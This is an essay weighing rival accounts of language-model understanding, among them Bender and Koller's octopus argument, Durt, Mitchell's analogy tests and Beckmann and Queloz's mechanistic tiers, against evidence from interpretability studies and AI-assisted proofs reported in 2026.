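Whether a piece of evidence shows that a model understands depends on what understanding is, and the main accounts disagree about that. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and what speakers intend to communicate with them. What speakers intend to communicate is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on text receives only the forms, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning.

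"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected those words with actual bears or sticks.

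This argument depends entirely on the training data, not on attention, so no discovery about attention heads could confirm or refute it. It would apply equally to a network without attention, but much less clearly to a transformer that also learns from pictures.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the conclusion follows from the definition of understanding. If understanding a form means connecting it with an intention, a system that has only forms is ruled out before anyone tests it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "meaning" and "understanding" as names for a single thing, and asks whether we can know in advance that there is any limit to what language alone can teach. It also argues that the octopus is a poor stand-in for a language model, because an animal that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already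 have some idea of communication and want to take part in it.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers an empirical reply, citing work that mapped word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text vector alone. The paper extends the point to sound and brain signals. The distribution of words in text must therefore preserve a good deal about how things in the world resemble each other.

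A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that the researchers had both sets of vectors and matched them, while the language model has only its own set. This is a fair answer if understanding requires an actual connection to bears and sticks. It is less convincing as a reason to expect a text-only model to give bad advice about them, since the model could still have the structure it needs to give good advice.

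### Life outside the text

Durt thinks that words get their meaning from situations, purposes and shared habits as well as from the objects they refer to, and that language has already shaped much of the world people talk about. In Durt's view, adding sensors and motors to a model would make no fundamental difference, because the model would only receive more data to relate to other data.

Durt defends this view against Christopher Manning. Manning argues that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows part of the word's meaning. He concludes that models also learn meanings from the connections between words. Durt replies that this person already understands most of the words in the explanation. Someone who knew every rule for combining Chinese characters, but not what any of them meant, would gain little from a Chinese book.

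Facts about attention cannot settle this dispute, because Durt's claim is about how a system relates to its surroundings, not about its parts. Test scores cannot settle it either, because Durt grants that calculations on text can replace a wider understanding of context far more than most people had imagined, and thinks we should ask how far this goes.

The claim about sensors is the weakest part of the account. A brain also receives only nerve signals, which it relates to other nerve signals. If that description is compatible with people living in a meaningful world, the matching description of a machine with sensors can't by itself show that the machine doesn't live in one. Insisting that it does would repeat the re-description fallacy. Durt could reply that people differ because, as babies, they take part in shared situations and behaviour before they can speak. That position is coherent,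 but it makes understanding depend on how a system lives and learns, and a machine might one day share more of that life.

### Concepts in new situations

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more practical criterion. In *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* (Science News, early 2024), she describes the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She argues that people can do this because they have concepts, or mental models of things like categories and events, which they extend to unfamiliar cases by analogy.

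Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested this with letter analogies like those Opiełka and colleagues later used. With the normal alphabet, people and models nearly always gave the expected answer. When Mitchell and Lewis reordered the alphabet, people still did well, but every GPT model tested got worse.

On this account, judging whether a model understands doesn't require looking inside it. Facts about attention could settle the question only if they could be used to prove that no transformer can pass such tests. Unlike the arguments from reference and context, this account also allows the answer to differ from model to model.

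The main difficulty with Mitchell's criterion is that a wrong answer can have several causes. A model that fails with a changed alphabet may have no general concept of "next", or it may have the concept but lose track of where the letters are. Opiełka and colleagues' experiments with shuffled alphabets also left the second possibility open. The criterion also needs a standard for how reliable a model must be, since reliability is a matter of degree and people make mistakes in unfamiliar situations too.

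### Connections inside the model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which a model could have to some extent, and look for evidence of them in the model's internal states.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which one internal state stands for the same thing under many descriptions. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found by applying a sparse autoencoder to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occur only when the input mentions or shows the bridge, so it is not just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

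Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model's internal state can correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge without representing it, since any model that predicts text well will have states that correlate with what the text is about. They therefore also require the state to play a causal role in what the model does. When researchers fixed the feature that correlates with the bridge at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

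Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that it can control the output. But that value is far outside ordinary operation, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model uses the feature when someone asks about San Francisco. Experiments that copy a state between two ordinary texts, such as those on names and months, give better evidence of how a model normally works.

The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, which requires factual connections between such features. A model at this tier would identify Michael Jordan as a basketball player because it has linked the two concepts, not just because the words often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with split country names provides some evidence of this kind, because Llama-2-7b's answers about capitals depended on an internal state for the country, not just on the pieces of its name.

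The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces many separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz's first indication that training can produce this is grokking. For a long time, a model seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it abruptly starts to solve new ones, and its internal complexity typically falls. Llama-3.1-8B's addition also fits this tier, since the same small group of neurons handles plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. The model often makes mistakes when turning the total back into a month, which shows that the procedure covers only part of the task.

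Beckmann and Queloz stress that these mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts in the same model. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands.

This account gives facts about a model's insides more weight than the other three do, but attention is only part of what matters. When "mud" and "fish" appear near "bank", attention heads collect these clues that the word means a riverbank. An attention map would show links to those words, but not whether the model had arrived at the concept of a riverbank or a financial bank.

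Someone who shares Durt's view could accept the results of all these experiments and still object that they show only a well-organised model of text. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. Many philosophers share this idea, but no experiment on a model can establish it. The resemblance to human concepts is also incomplete, since models group items much as people do but poorly reflect which members of a group people find typical.

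### What the proofs of 2026 refute

If language models could not abstract, we would expect them to fail at previously unsolved problems that require general concepts. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof must cover every case and a computer can verify it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in a plane. He had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory, a field far from geometry.

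The model used standard tools in a nonstandard way. According to the mathematician Will Sawin, the natural approach was to use larger and larger parts of one richer number system, which only reproduces Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as innovative but not definitive, since mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

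The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, is harder for a sceptic to call a clever combination of known ideas. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, describes the central construction as a "completely new bizarre code" in messages that her husband quotes in a blog post (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

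A code here is a redundant way of writing down a possible solution, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz notes that the new code is neither the long code nor the short code, which were both already known. She thinks there may also be a proof that uses a more natural code. A model that could only reproduce or blend constructions from its training data would probably not produce the new code.

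The third case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that two independent groups confirmed it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had found mostly familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, but his first impression of this proof was that its ideas were different. Because Alpöge worked on the proof, it is less direct evidence of what a model can do alone.

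These results refute the claim that language models cannot go beyond familiar patterns or apply abstract concepts to new problems. They also rebut the suspicion that readers supply all the meaning in a model's output. People have to check that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture, but Lean then accepts or rejects the proof without anyone having to interpret it. Beckmann and Queloz note that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent GPT models, so the results are evidence about attention only if these models are still transformers, as is commonly assumed.

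They are less decisive about Mitchell's criterion, which requires reliability. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and released 372 groups of results, or roughly one for every 11 problems. No human mathematician could match that rate on open research problems, but it doesn't show how reliable the same model is in everyday situations that people find easy.

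The proofs do not affect the arguments from reference and lived context either. Those arguments matter least in mathematics, because text can define mathematical objects completely. Someone can therefore hold that a model has mastered number theory and still doubt that it knows what a bear is.

We also do not know what happened inside the models. A proof is an output, and finding the states that produced it would require experiments like those on GPT-2 and Llama. It is difficult to see how links between particular tokens could lead to a new construction that works in every case, but we do not know how much came from general concepts and how much from trying many possibilities.

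Several mathematicians have raised a different worry about understanding, that the proofs explain very little. Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the Riemann proof does not answer the question "why?" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), that proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI.

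These complaints are mainly about what people can learn from the proofs. Some excellent mathematicians explain things badly, so a bad explanation is weak evidence that its author lacks understanding. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one part of the construction achieves, it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper, which is a small sign that a model can reorganise such a proof as well as write it down.

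### Why GPT-2 settles so little about later models

Most of the detailed evidence about mechanisms comes from GPT-2. Its failures aren't necessarily limits of transformers, because a trained model's abilities depend on its size and training data as well as its architecture. OpenAI's GPT-2 models did badly on patterns such as ABA, but Li and Webb's new models with the same architecture learned them.

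An older dispute went similarly. Critics had long argued that neural networks could not recombine familiar parts systematically, as people do when they understand "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "twice". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes how researchers tested this with SCAN, a set of artificial commands whose test includes combinations absent from the training data. Early networks did poorly. Later transformers had good to perfect scores, some through changes to their design and others through changes to their training alone.

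GPT-2 small's design limits it to 12 layers of computation before it predicts the next token. Later models have more layers. They can also write out intermediate steps, and each token they write passes through all the layers again, so a whole solution can use more computation than a single prediction allows.

A later model's success also doesn't show that an earlier model with a similar design understood its task. GPT-2 shares its basic design with many later models, but not what they learned. It did no better than guessing at adding months, and another model's proof in 2026 is no reason to think that GPT-2 understood the questions.

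Evidence that a design permits an ability does carry over. GPT-2 small represents the position of a repeated name separately from the name itself, so a transformer with 124 million parameters can do this. Its apparent failure to represent who received the drink shows only that this training run did not produce the ability, or that researchers have not yet found it.
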